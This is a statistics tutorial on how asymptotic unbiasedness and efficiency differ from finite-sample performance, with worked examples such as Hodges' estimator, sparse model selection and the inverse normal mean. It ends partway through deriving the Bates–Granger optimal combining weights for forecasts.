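# Asymptotic unbiasedness and asymptotic efficiency in forecast combination, and what they guarantee in small samples

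## What do "unbiased" and "efficient" mean for an estimator and for a forecast?

Forecast combination merges several forecasts of the same quantity into one. The idea goes back at least to 1906, when Francis Galton found at an ox-weighing competition that the average of 787 guesses was very close to the animal's weight. The modern literature begins with a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger on how to weight two forecasts to minimise the variance of the combined forecast's error. By 2021 nearly 14 per cent of published forecasting papers dealt with combination, according to *Forecast combinations*, a survey by Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022).

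Suppose a forecaster wants to combine five institutions' forecasts of next year's inflation into one. The forecaster has a record of what each institution predicted on twenty past occasions and what then happened. The simple average gives each forecast a weight of one fifth and needs no record. Another method computes the weights from those twenty occasions, giving more weight to institutions with better records. With a long enough record, the second method should be more accurate, yet the simple average often does better in practice. Wang and colleagues, among others, call this the forecast combination puzzle.

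The theoretical case for a method of combining forecasts usually rests on the claim that it is "unbiased" and "efficient". Both words have exact meanings for estimators and different, equally exact meanings in forecast evaluation, so a method can satisfy one meaning of a word without satisfying another.

### Bias, variance and mean squared error

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess, $\hat\theta$, at a fixed unknown number, $\theta$. For the forecaster, $\theta$ could be the weight that the best possible combination would give to the first institution, and $\hat\theta$ the weight computed from the record. A different set of twenty past outcomes would have produced a different guess, so $\hat\theta$ is random even though $\theta$ is fixed.

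The bias of the estimator is its average miss over all the samples that might have turned up, $E(\hat\theta)-\theta$. Its variance measures how far the guesses scatter around their own average, wherever that average lies. The mean squared error, or MSE, is the average squared distance from the truth. To see how the three fit together, write $\bar\theta$ for $E(\hat\theta)$ and split the miss into two pieces, $\hat\theta-\theta=(\hat\theta-\bar\theta)+(\bar\theta-\theta)$. Squaring and averaging gives

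$$E(\hat\theta-\theta)^2 = E(\hat\theta-\bar\theta)^2 + 2(\bar\theta-\theta)\,E(\hat\theta-\bar\theta) + (\bar\theta-\theta)^2 .$$

The middle term is zero, because $\hat\theta$ departs from its own average by nothing on average. What remains is variance plus squared bias.

A biased method can therefore have a lower MSE than an unbiased one if its variance is lower by more than its squared bias. UW-Madison's *Lecture 17. Relative Efficiency, Cramér-Rao Bound* (2011) gives an example in which observations are uniformly distributed between zero and an unknown ceiling $\theta$. Twice the sample mean is an unbiased estimator of $\theta$, with an MSE of $\theta^2/(3n)$ for $n$ observations. The largest observation is a biased estimator, because it never exceeds $\theta$ and nearly always falls below it, but its MSE is $2\theta^2/[(n+1)(n+2)]$. With twenty observations, the square root of the MSE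 is about 13 per cent of $\theta$ for the unbiased estimator and about 6.6 per cent for the biased one.

### What happens as the sample grows

Exact bias and variance are often hard to calculate, so statisticians study what happens as $n$ goes to infinity. An estimator is consistent if, for any margin of error, however small, the probability that $\hat\theta$ misses $\theta$ by more than that margin goes to zero. UW-Madison's *Lecture 14* (2018) treats consistency as a minimum requirement. An estimator that would still be wrong with unlimited data is not worth using, but many consistent estimators are poor.

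*Terminology* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, distinguishes two uses of "asymptotically unbiased". In the first, the bias tends to zero, so $E(\hat\theta_n)\to\theta$. In the second, the scaled error $\sqrt n(\hat\theta_n-\theta)$ converges to a limiting distribution centred on zero. Scaling by $\sqrt n$ keeps the error from vanishing in the limit, since the errors of most familiar estimators shrink like $1/\sqrt n$.

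The second sense is stricter, and the MSE formula shows why the difference matters. Suppose an estimator has variance $v/n$ and bias $c/\sqrt n$. Its bias goes to zero, so it is asymptotically unbiased in the first sense. But its squared bias, $c^2/n$, shrinks no faster than its variance, so bias makes up the same share of the MSE at a million observations as at a hundred. When estimators are asymptotically unbiased in the second sense, bias becomes a negligible part of their error as the sample grows, and one can compare them by their variances alone. *Terminology* lists some respectable estimators that do not meet this stricter definition, including the lasso, a regression method that pulls coefficients towards zero.

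An estimator in UW-Madison's *Lecture 14* passes both tests. It estimates $p(1-p)$ from $n$ yes-or-no observations by replacing $p$ with the observed share of yeses, and its bias is exactly $-p(1-p)/n$. When $p=0.3$, the true value is 0.21. With twenty observations, the estimate is 0.0105 too low on average, and the squared bias makes up about 6 per cent of the MSE. With two thousand observations, that share is less than 0.1 per cent.

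A consistent estimator with a finite mean need not be asymptotically unbiased in the first sense, although the blog post says it must be and dismisses that sense as uninteresting for this reason. For example, an estimator that equals $\theta + n$ with probability $1/n$ and $\theta$ otherwise is consistent and has a finite mean at every sample size, but its bias is always 1. An asymptotically unbiased estimator need not be consistent either. Using only the first observation of a sample to estimate the population mean is unbiased at every $n$, but the estimate doesn't become more accurate as $n$ grows. Some textbooks use a third definition, based on the mean of a limiting distribution instead of the limit of the means. *Lecture 14* adopts it, and by that definition every consistent estimator is asymptotically unbiased.

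### Asymptotic efficiency and its yardstick

How small can the variance get? The answer depends on how much the data reveal about $\theta$, which statisticians measure by Fisher information. If $f(x;\theta)$ is the probability or density of a single observation, then

$$I(\theta)=E\left[\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\log f(X;\theta)\right)^2\right].$$

The Fisher information $I(\theta)$ measures how much a small change in $\theta$ would change which data are likely. Under mild smoothness conditions, every unbiased estimator based on $n$ independent observations has a variance of at least $1/(nI(\theta))$, which is called the Cramér–Rao bound. For the mean of a normal population with variance $\sigma^2$, the information is $1/\sigma^2$, so the bound is $\sigma^2/n$, which is exactly the variance of the sample mean.

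A biased estimator can have a variance below the floor for unbiased estimators. Breheny, in lectures on likelihood theory at the University of Iowa, gives the floor for an estimator with bias $b(\theta)$ as $(1+b'(\theta))^2/(nI(\theta))$, where $b'$ is the rate at which the bias changes with $\theta$. For example, an estimator that ignores the data and always returns 3 has bias $3-\theta$, so $b'=-1$ and the floor is zero, which matches the estimator's variance.

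The large-sample version drops the demand for exact unbiasedness. In the definition of Duchi (2021), in *(Relative) Efficiency of Estimators and Basic Tests using Fisher Information*, an estimator is efficient if

$$\sqrt n(\hat\theta_n-\theta)\to N\left(0,\,1/I(\theta)\right),$$

that is, if the magnified error tends to a normal distribution with mean zero and the Cramér–Rao variance. So asymptotic efficiency contains asymptotic unbiasedness in the strict sense, and it permits bias at every actual sample size. An example in UW-Madison's *Lecture 14* concerns a count, such as accidents per day, that follows a Poisson distribution with mean $\theta$. One wants the probability of a day with no accidents, which equals $e^{-\theta}$. The share of accident-free days in the record is unbiased. Putting the average count into the formula gives $e^{-\bar X}$, which is biased upwards at every sample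 size and yet asymptotically efficient. If $\theta=1$ and the record covers twenty days, the biased estimator has about 60 per cent of the unbiased one's MSE.

Joseph Hodges devised an estimator of a normal mean whose limiting variance can fall below $1/I(\theta)$. It returns the sample mean unless that lies within $n^{-1/4}$ of zero, in which case it returns zero. Its limiting variance is zero when the true mean is zero and matches the sample mean's otherwise. Theorists exclude such estimators by comparing only *regular* estimators, whose limiting distribution stays the same when the true value shifts by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. Among regular estimators, $1/I(\theta)$ is the smallest limiting variance.

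Efficiency can also compare two estimators, and Duchi explains it through the sample sizes they need to be equally accurate. The usual example compares the median with the mean. For a distribution symmetric about its centre, the error of the sample median, multiplied by the square root of the sample size, has limiting variance $1/(4f^2)$, where $f$ is the height of the density at the centre. For a normal distribution, that height is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, so the variance is $\pi\sigma^2/2$, compared with $\sigma^2$ for the mean. The mean's variance divided by the median's is $2/\pi$, or about 64 per cent, so a median of 100 observations is roughly as accurate as a mean of 64.

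That figure is a limit, and with five normal observations the median's efficiency is nearer 70 per cent. The figure also applies to the normal distribution, and any claim that a method is efficient depends on the distribution assumed for the errors. If the errors instead follow a double-exponential distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, the limiting variance of the median is half that of the mean, so the median is more efficient.

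### The same words for forecasts

The outcome being forecast has not happened yet and is itself random, so even someone who knew every relevant probability would make errors. Forecasts therefore need different definitions from estimators, and the standard ones come from Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. Write $A$ for the outcome, $P$ for the forecast and $u=A-P$ for the error. The forecast is unbiased if $E(u)=0$, so that overshoots and undershoots cancel in the long run. Predicting the long-run average of inflation every year is enough to be unbiased, and Mincer and Zarnowitz remark that unbiasedness by itself implies nothing about accuracy.

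Efficiency, in their sense, is about the pattern of the errors. Fit a straight line that predicts outcomes from forecasts,

$$A=\alpha+\beta P+v .$$

The slope $\beta$ equals one exactly when the error is uncorrelated with the forecast. If the slope is below one, outcomes tend to fall short of high forecasts and exceed low ones, and anyone who noticed could improve the forecasts by pulling them towards the middle. The mean squared error then splits into three parts,

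$$E(u^2)=[E(u)]^2+(1-\beta)^2\sigma^2(P)+(1-\rho^2)\,\sigma^2(A),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. The first part is due to bias and the second to inefficiency. The third is what no straight-line correction can remove.

Mincer and Zarnowitz applied this to business forecasts of the American economy for 1953 to 1963 and found the two faults in different sets of forecasts. One set put consumer spending $8.8 billion too low on average, against a mean of $296 billion, and bias accounted for 76 per cent of its mean squared error. Another missed gross national product by only $1.8 billion on average, against a mean of $458 billion. Bias accounted for under 5 per cent of its mean squared error, but 55 per cent came from the slope, because the forecasts were too high in high years and too low in low ones. Each set covered eleven years, and with so few outcomes even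 an unbiased and efficient forecaster would show some bias and a slope other than one. Mincer and Zarnowitz therefore tested whether the departures were larger than chance would produce.

The usual test is of the joint hypothesis that $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$. People often call it a test of unbiasedness, although Holden and Peel (1990), in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, point out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary for unbiasedness. The average error is $\alpha+(\beta-1)E(P)$, which can be zero even when $\alpha\neq 0$ and $\beta\neq 1$. If inflation forecasts average 2 per cent, with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the average error is zero, but outcomes average 3 per cent after a forecast of 4 per cent and 1 per cent after a forecast of 0. These forecasts are unbiased and fail the joint test only because they are inefficient.

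A slope of one shows that the forecast does not predict its own error, but other information might. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, therefore defines an efficient forecast as one that contains all the information available when the forecaster made it. Nobody can check whether a forecast meets that standard, so Nordhaus tests a weaker version in which the information consists of past forecasts. If a forecaster revises next year's growth figure upwards in March, that should not predict the direction of the June revision. If the June revision tends to be upwards too, the forecaster was too slow to take in the news. In tests on macroeconomic, energy and oil-price forecasts, Nordhaus found that successive revisions were positively correlated in 50 of 51 cases.

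### Probabilities and aggregators

When the forecast is a probability, the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) treats the probability as an estimator of that outcome. A forecast between 0 and 1 can never exactly equal the outcome, but a forecaster can still be calibrated, meaning that, for example, 70 per cent of the events given a probability of 0.7 happen. Calibration is unbiasedness given the stated probability, which is a stricter condition than errors that average zero. Suppose a forecaster says 0.9 for half the events and 0.1 for the other half, and the events happen 70 and 30 per cent of the time. The errors average zero overall, but the forecaster is miscalibrated at both values, and a line fitted to the outcomes against the forecasts would have a slope of one half instead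 of one.

A calibrated forecaster may know very little, since quoting the base rate for every event is calibrated too. Satopää, in *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters*, defines efficiency for an aggregator, which is any rule that turns several forecasts into one. An aggregator is efficient if it equals the expected outcome given all the individual forecasts, $E(Y\mid X_1,\dots,X_m)$, and so uses all the information in them. In the paper's example, two calibrated doctors each put the probability that a patient is healthy at 0.9, one after looking only at a scan and the other only at a blood test. Any average of their forecasts is 0.9, although the two results together are stronger evidence of good health than either alone. If 80 per cent of such patients are healthy, and the two tests err independently given the patient's true state, Bayes' rule gives about 0.95. Satopää proves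 that averages are almost never efficient in this sense when forecasters are calibrated and hold different information.

For a forecast aggregator, "efficient" means nearly the opposite of what it means for an estimator. An efficient estimator varies as little as possible around a fixed target, whereas an efficient aggregator varies at least as much as any of the calibrated forecasts it combines, because its target moves and a better-informed forecast follows it more closely. For a calibrated forecast $X$ of an outcome $Y$, the mean squared error equals the variance of $Y$ minus the variance of $X$, so a calibrated forecast that varies more has a smaller error. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues use both senses in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, where they expect an average of transformed probabilities to be "an efficient noise reducer but not an efficient integrator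 of information".

### Both vocabularies at once

Both sets of definitions apply to a combining method with estimated weights. The weights are estimators of fixed numbers, and the combined figure is a forecast, which one can check for bias or test by regressing outcomes on it. Holden and Peel (1989), in *Unbiasedness, Efficiency and the Combination of Forecasts*, consider how to determine whether forecasts are unbiased and what the answer implies for combining them, using British forecasts from the London Business School, the National Institute, the Henley Centre, the brokers Phillips and Drew, and the OECD. When every forecast has errors that average zero, so does any combination with fixed weights that sum to one. Efficiency does not carry over in the same way. If one institution's forecast still helps to predict the combination's error, the combination is inefficient even if every forecast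 in it is unbiased, and different weights would do better.

In an earlier paper, *An empirical investigation of combinations of economic forecasts*, Holden and Peel (1986) use "efficient" in the statistician's sense. They argue that if the forecasts are unbiased, a combination that uses this fact will be more efficient than an unrestricted one. With an unrestricted regression, the forecaster with five institutions has to estimate five weights and a constant from twenty outcomes. Dropping the constant and making the weights sum to one leaves only four weights to estimate. In their data on British growth and inflation, a restricted combination of econometric forecasts beat both the unrestricted combination and the simple average, so the combination puzzle has exceptions.

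The forecasting definitions differ mainly in which information must not predict the forecast error. Unbiasedness requires only that the error average zero overall. Calibration requires that the stated forecast not predict the error, and Nordhaus's weak efficiency requires the same of past revisions. For an efficient aggregator, the full set of forecasts being combined must not predict the error.

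| Property | Belongs to | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Asymptotically unbiased | an estimator | The bias tends to zero as the sample grows |
| Asymptotically unbiased, strict sense | an estimator | The magnified error has a limiting distribution centred on zero |
| Asymptotically efficient | an estimator | The magnified error has the smallest limiting variance open to a regular estimator |
| Unbiased | a forecast | The errors average zero |
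| Calibrated | a probability forecast | Events given probability $p$ happen a fraction $p$ of the time |
| Efficient | a forecast | Available information does not predict the error |
| Efficient | an aggregator | The result equals the expected outcome given all the forecasts |

From here on, "asymptotically unbiased" has the meaning in the first row unless the strict sense is specified, and "asymptotically efficient" has the meaning in the third. An "unbiased forecast" has errors that average zero. When "efficient" describes a forecast or an aggregator, the sense is specified. For estimated weights, the sample size $T$ is the number of past outcomes, which is twenty for the forecaster with five institutions.

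## Why do good large-sample properties promise nothing at a fixed sample size?

Asymptotic unbiasedness and asymptotic efficiency describe how an estimator behaves in the limit as the sample grows. A sequence can begin with any values and still reach the same limit, so neither property restricts how an estimator performs on the twenty past outcomes in the inflation forecaster's record.

### Each property without the other

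If we draw $n$ independent observations from a normal population with variance $\sigma^2$ and average only half of them, the result is unbiased for the population mean at every sample size. Its variance is $2\sigma^2/n$, twice that of the full sample mean, so its efficiency is 50 per cent however large $n$ becomes.

The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance has the opposite combination. It averages the squared deviations from the sample mean,

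$$\hat\sigma^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (X_i-\bar X)^2,$$

and it is asymptotically efficient when the population is normal. But observations lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, so the expected value of $\hat\sigma^2$ is $(n-1)\sigma^2/n$, which is too low at every finite $n$. With ten observations it is 10 per cent too low on average.

Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ removes the bias of the sample variance but increases its MSE. With ten observations, the MSE is $0.19\sigma^4$ for the biased version and $0.22\sigma^4$ for the unbiased one. The two versions have the same limiting distribution, so asymptotic theory gives no reason to prefer either.

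### A bias that vanishes too late

Let $\bar X$ be the mean of $n$ observations from a normal population with variance 1. The estimator $\bar X+1000/n$ of the population mean has bias $1000/n$, which goes to zero. The bias times $\sqrt n$ is $1000/\sqrt n$, which also goes to zero, so the error times $\sqrt n$ has the same mean-zero limiting distribution as it does for the sample mean. The estimator is therefore asymptotically unbiased in both senses, and asymptotically efficient. With 100 observations, its bias is 10 and its MSE is 100.01, compared with an MSE of 0.01 for the sample mean.

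The ratio of the two MSEs is $1+10^6/n$. It falls to 2 at a million observations and to 1.01 at a hundred million.

Geyer (2012), in *Asymptotics of Maximum Likelihood without the LLN or CLT*, describes an estimator that equals 42 for every sample smaller than ten billion and the maximum-likelihood estimate otherwise. This estimator has all the asymptotic properties of maximum likelihood. Geyer uses it to explain the statistician Lucien Le Cam's remark that limit theorems are "logically devoid of content about what happens at any particular n".

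Asymptotic theory doesn't rule out either estimator, though nobody would use them. Many ordinary estimators have a bias of roughly $c/n$ for some constant $c$. In the earlier example of estimating $p(1-p)$ from yes-or-no observations, $c$ was at most a quarter in size, and the bias was harmless at twenty observations. The first-order limit is the same whether $c$ is a quarter or a thousand, so judging whether the bias matters at $n=20$ requires working out $c$ separately.

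### An estimator with no average

Estimating a star's distance is a more natural example. The distance in parsecs is the reciprocal of the star's parallax in arcseconds, the small angle by which the star appears to shift as the Earth goes round the Sun. Astronomers treat the error in the measured parallax as normally distributed. *The Curious Problem of the Normal Inverse Mean* (Ghosh, Chatterjee and Datta, 2024) studies how to estimate the distance from such a measurement.

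Suppose $\bar X$ is the mean of $n$ normal measurements with true mean $\mu\neq 0$ and known variance $\sigma^2$. The obvious estimator of $1/\mu$ is $1/\bar X$, which is also the maximum-likelihood estimator. Close to $\mu$, the curve $1/x$ is nearly a straight line with slope $-1/\mu^2$, so the error of $1/\bar X$ is about $-(\bar X-\mu)/\mu^2$. It follows that

$$\sqrt n\left(\frac1{\bar X}-\frac1\mu\right)\to N\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^4}\right),$$

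and this limiting variance is the smallest that a regular estimator can have.

Yet $1/\bar X$ has no expected value at any sample size. The density of $\bar X$ is positive at zero for every $n$ and nearly constant close to zero. Values of $\bar X$ between 0.001 and 0.002 are therefore about a tenth as likely as values between 0.01 and 0.02, but their reciprocals are ten times larger, so the two bands add about the same amount to the average size of $1/\bar X$. Infinitely many such bands lie between these and zero, so the total is infinite. More data make each band's contribution smaller, but never zero.

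The bias of $1/\bar X$ is therefore undefined and its MSE is infinite, even though the estimator is asymptotically unbiased in the strict sense. That sense concerns the limiting distribution, and an estimator's distribution can converge even when rare, enormous errors leave it without a mean. The strict sense is therefore a stronger requirement than a vanishing bias only for estimators whose means converge along with their distributions.

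How much this matters in practice depends on how many standard errors the true mean is from zero. If the standard error of $\bar X$ is half of $\mu$, the estimate has the wrong sign about 2.3 per cent of the time. A measurement one standard error too low doubles the estimated distance, while one that is one standard error too high reduces it by only a third. Ghosh and colleagues therefore call the usual symmetric interval around the estimate unreliable when the parallax is near zero. If the standard error is a tenth of $\mu$, the probability of a wrong sign is below one in $10^{23}$, and the normal approximation is good for almost any purpose. The MSE is infinite in both cases, so an infinite MSE alone is a poor guide to how the estimator will behave.

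A small change to the formula makes the MSE finite. One alternative that Ghosh and colleagues discuss is $\bar X/(\bar X^2+s^2)$, where $s$ is the standard error of $\bar X$. Its absolute value never exceeds $1/(2s)$, and its MSE is finite at every $n$. It differs from $1/\bar X$ by an amount of order $1/n$, so the two estimators have the same limiting distribution. First-order asymptotics therefore cannot be used to tell them apart, even though the MSE of $1/\bar X$ is infinite.

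Requiring exact unbiasedness doesn't help. *Unbiased estimation in one-parameter exponential families* (Bhagwat and Marchand, 2025) shows that no unbiased estimator of $1/\mu$ exists when $\mu$ can be any number, because the expected value of any estimator changes smoothly as $\mu$ passes through zero and $1/\mu$ does not. V. G. Voinov found in 1985 that an unbiased estimator does exist if $\mu$ is known to be positive. For a single observation $X$ with variance 1, it is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $X$, divided by the standard normal density at $X$. When $X=2$ the estimate is 0.42, which is reasonable, but when $X=-3$ it is 225. The estimates grow so fast as $X$ becomes more negative that this estimator has infinite MSE too.

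### Hodges' estimator, step by step

Hodges' estimator has a finite MSE at every sample size, and its limiting variance is never larger than the sample mean's. But at each sample size it performs badly at a different true value, so its limiting variance at any fixed value doesn't reflect the problem.

Suppose we have $n$ observations from a normal population with unknown mean $\theta$ and variance 1. As before, the estimate is the sample mean, or zero if the sample mean is within $n^{-1/4}$ of zero. This cut-off shrinks as the sample grows, but more slowly than the standard error, which is $n^{-1/2}$.

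If $\theta=0$, the cut-off is $n^{1/4}$ standard errors from the truth. That distance grows without limit, so the probability that the estimate is exactly zero tends to one. If $\theta\neq0$, the cut-off eventually falls far below $|\theta|$, and the estimate is almost always the sample mean.

With 100 observations, the standard error is 0.1 and the cut-off is 0.316. Suppose $\theta$ is also 0.316. The sample mean falls below the cut-off half the time, and the estimate is then zero, with a squared error of 0.1. In the other half of samples the estimate is the sample mean, whose average squared error is 0.01. The MSE is

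$$\tfrac12(0.1)+\tfrac12(0.01)=0.055,$$

or 5.5 times that of the sample mean. The same calculation at other true values gives the following.

| True mean | MSE of Hodges' estimator, $n=100$ | MSE of the sample mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.011 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| 0.316 | 0.055 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.017 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.010 |

The estimator does much better than the sample mean at zero but worse over a range of nearby values. As the sample grows, that range narrows but the relative loss gets worse. When the true mean is exactly at the cut-off, the estimator's MSE is about $\tfrac12\sqrt n+\tfrac12$ times the sample mean's, which is about 50 times with ten thousand observations and about 500 times with a million.

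### Pointwise and uniform convergence

If the true mean stays at 0.316 as the sample grows, the MSE of Hodges' estimator is about twice that of the sample mean with 400 observations and practically equal to it with 1,000. The limit theorem is correct for this value of $\theta$, as it is for every other. But with 1,000 observations the cut-off is 0.178, and if the true mean is also 0.178, the MSE of Hodges' estimator is 16 times that of the sample mean.

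Convergence of this kind is pointwise. Write $R_n(\theta)$ for $n$ times the MSE and $R(\theta)$ for its limit. Pointwise convergence means that $R_n(\theta)\to R(\theta)$ for each fixed $\theta$, and the sample size needed to get close may differ from one $\theta$ to the next. Uniform convergence requires the largest gap to vanish,

$$\sup_\theta\left|R_n(\theta)-R(\theta)\right|\to 0,$$

so that one sample size is enough for every $\theta$ at once. Someone who relies on a pointwise result needs to know whether the sample is large enough for the true $\theta$, and $\theta$ is the unknown quantity that the sample is meant to reveal.

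Even uniform convergence doesn't determine how large the sample has to be. For $\bar X+1000/n$, the scaled MSE is $1+10^6/n$ whatever the true mean, so convergence is uniform. But the estimator is useless at $n=100$, where the scaled MSE is 10,001 and its limit is 1. Uniformity does provide a single sample-size threshold that works for every true mean and so could be calculated in advance.

Confidence intervals fail in the same way. With 100 observations and a true mean of 0.2, Hodges' estimate is zero in about 88 per cent of samples. A nominal 95 per cent interval, taken as the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, then reaches only to 0.196 and misses the true mean. Across all samples, the interval covers the true mean about 10 per cent of the time. *Confidence Sets Based on Sparse Estimators Are Necessarily Large* (2007) collects earlier proofs that the worst-case coverage of such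 intervals falls to zero as the sample grows, although for each fixed $\theta$ the coverage tends to the stated level.

### Estimators that follow model selection

Hodges meant the estimator as a counterexample, but many practical methods have the same structure. An analyst with eight candidate predictors often uses the data to decide which ones matter, estimates their coefficients and sets the others to zero. A forecaster does the same when dropping the institutions that seem to add nothing and estimating weights for those that remain.

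Some selection methods are *sparse*, meaning that the probability that they set a truly zero coefficient to zero tends to one as the sample grows. Jianqing Fan and Runze Li showed in 2001 that a penalised regression method called SCAD can have this property while estimating the other coefficients as accurately, in the limit, as if it were known in advance which coefficients were zero. They called this combination the oracle property.

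In *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator* (2007), Leeb and Pötscher prove that every sparse estimator has the defect of Hodges' estimator. Its largest MSE over all possible coefficients, multiplied by $n$, goes to infinity as the sample size $n$ grows, while the same quantity stays bounded for least squares with all predictors included.

Suppose a coefficient is $s/\sqrt n$ for some fixed number $s$. Samples from this model are so similar to samples from a model with a coefficient of zero that any event whose probability tends to one under the zero-coefficient model also has a probability tending to one under this model. A sparse method returns zero with a probability tending to one when the coefficient is zero, so it must also do so when the coefficient is $s/\sqrt n$. The squared error multiplied by $n$ is then $s^2$, and $s$ can be arbitrarily large.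 For example, with 100 observations and a true mean of 0.1, which corresponds to $s=1$, Hodges' estimator returns zero 98 per cent of the time.

Leeb and Pötscher also reran the simulation that Fan and Li had used to recommend SCAD. In the original, five of the eight predictors had coefficients of exactly zero, and SCAD did well. Leeb and Pötscher moved those five coefficients away from zero by $\gamma/\sqrt n$, for 101 values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 8. SCAD still did well when the five coefficients were very close to zero or quite large, but did poorly in between, where it is hard to tell from the data whether a coefficient is zero. In the worst case, least squares was better by a factor of about 2 with 60 observations and about 3 with 960. With Fan and Li's original tuning, which does not guarantee sparsity, the worst-case factor was also about 2 but did not keep growing with the sample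 size.

*On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) finds the erratic behaviour near any set of coefficients in which at least one takes the special value that the method favours. The problem can therefore occur even when some coefficients are far from zero.

Sparse selection also makes the worst-case error shrink more slowly as the sample grows. Quadrupling the sample halves the sample mean's typical error, but the worst-case error of Hodges' estimator shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes about sixteen times the data. The adaptive lasso penalises coefficients more heavily when a first estimate of them is small. *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator* proves a similar slowdown for this method when it is tuned to select the right model in the limit.

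Many analysts select a model and then report standard errors as if they had known the model from the start. In *Model Selection and Inference* (2005), Leeb and Pötscher call it a myth that a consistent selection method makes this harmless in large samples. In a later paper, they quote the statistician Jaroslav Hájek's warning that a limit that is not uniform may have features that are "not even approximately true for any finite n".

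They argue against sparsity, but not against all shrinkage, which is any method that pulls estimates towards a fixed value. They expect some shrinkage to help when a model has many coefficients relative to the sample size, and note that James–Stein estimation, a form of shrinkage, beats the usual limit at some points without the same harm.

### When is a limit a good approximation?

Exact calculations are often impossible, and asymptotic theory suggests methods that frequently work well. Geyer therefore defends asymptotics as a heuristic that one should check on the problem at hand.

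Geyer argues that the normal approximation for a maximum likelihood estimate should be judged by the shape of the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the data as a function of the parameters, rather than by the sample size. If the log-likelihood is exactly quadratic with constant curvature, the estimate is exactly normal at any sample size, and if it is nearly so, the estimate is nearly normal. Geyer checked the approximation by simulation in an example from genetics, where all the individuals may be related and there is no obvious way for the sample to "go to infinity". A confidence interval for heritability still needed a correction for bias with 500 individuals, but not with 2,000.

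An alternative to simulation is a theorem that bounds the error at the actual sample size. The best-known is the Berry–Esseen bound for a mean of independent observations. Let $S_n=\sqrt n(\bar X-\mu)/\sigma$, and let $\Phi$ be the normal distribution function that $S_n$ approaches. Then at every $n$,

$$\sup_x\left|P(S_n\le x)-\Phi(x)\right|\le\frac{0.469\,\kappa}{\sqrt n},\qquad \kappa=\frac{E|X-\mu|^3}{\sigma^3}.$$

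Unlike a limit theorem, this bound holds at every sample size. But it has to cover the least favourable distribution with a given $\kappa$, so it is usually far too pessimistic for any other. *Explicit non-asymptotic bounds for the distance to the first-order Edgeworth expansion* (Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch, 2021) applies it to a one-sided test of a mean, allowing tails up to a stated heaviness that covers most textbook distributions. For a test meant to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time, the bound exceeds 5 percentage points until the sample passes 2,375 observations. For a 1 per cent test, it exceeds 1 percentage point until the sample passes 59,389. A better constant would not change much, because the 0.469 cannot go below about 0.41.

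Higher-order expansions are often closer to the truth. The first-order Edgeworth expansion corrects the normal approximation for skewness, $\lambda$:

$$P(S_n\le x)\approx\Phi(x)+\frac{\lambda}{6\sqrt n}(1-x^2)\varphi(x),$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. Suppose twenty observations come from an exponential distribution, which has a skewness of 2. The normal approximation puts the probability that $S_n$ exceeds 1.645 at 5 per cent, the Edgeworth expansion puts it at 6.3 per cent, and the exact figure is 6.05 per cent. The Berry–Esseen bound allows an error of 25 percentage points in either direction. Derumigny and colleagues provide explicit error bounds for the expansion as well, but these improve on Berry–Esseen mainly in samples of a few thousand, which is no help with twenty.

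Even a tight bound of this kind would not limit the MSE, because it limits only errors in probabilities. A very rare event can change the MSE greatly while hardly changing any probability. If an otherwise accurate estimator misses by 1,000 in one of every thousand samples, no probability changes by more than 0.001, but the MSE rises by about 1,000. The standard bound is also limited to a mean with known variance, so an estimator that selects a model or divides by an estimated quantity needs its own bound.

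Simulation can measure the MSE of any estimator directly, provided that it covers the right cases. The parametric bootstrap, which Geyer recommends, estimates the model's parameters, draws artificial samples from the fitted model and measures how well the estimator performs on them. With Hodges' estimator, 100 observations and a true mean of 0.316, half of all samples give an estimate of zero. A bootstrap based on an estimate of zero would put the MSE at about 0.0002, nearly 300 times too low.

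More sophisticated estimates of the estimator's accuracy face a related problem. *Can one estimate the conditional distribution of post-model-selection estimators?* proves that no method can estimate the distribution of a post-model-selection estimator, given the model selected, with an error that becomes small uniformly over the possible parameter values. Geyer points out, however, that one can still simulate over a wider region than the estimate suggests. For Hodges' estimator, simulating every true mean within two standard errors of the cut-off would reveal the loss.

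## How are the best combining weights derived, and what keeps the combination unbiased?

Bates and Granger (1969), in *The combination of forecasts*, combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, using weights computed from past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower MSE than either set. The derivation of the best weights assumes that the variances and covariances of the errors are known, so weights estimated from data are approximations to the best weights.

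### Two unbiased forecasts

Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be forecasts of an outcome $y$, with errors $e_1=y-f_1$ and $e_2=y-f_2$. If the first forecast has weight $w$ and the second has $1-w$, the error of the combination is

$$e_c=y-wf_1-(1-w)f_2=we_1+(1-w)e_2 .$$

The last step works only because the weights sum to one, so that $y = wy + (1-w)y$. If both errors average zero, so does $e_c$ for any fixed $w$, including 0.5, 0.9 and −3. Unbiasedness therefore gives no reason to prefer one fixed weight to another.

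The choice depends on the variance. Write $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ for the error variances and $\sigma_{12}$ for the covariance, which is the average product of the two errors. The combination's error variance is

$$V(w)=w^2\sigma_1^2+(1-w)^2\sigma_2^2+2w(1-w)\sigma_{12}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w^*=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\sigma_{12}}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\sigma_{12}},\qquad V(w^*)=\frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2-\sigma_{12}^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\sigma_{12}} .$$

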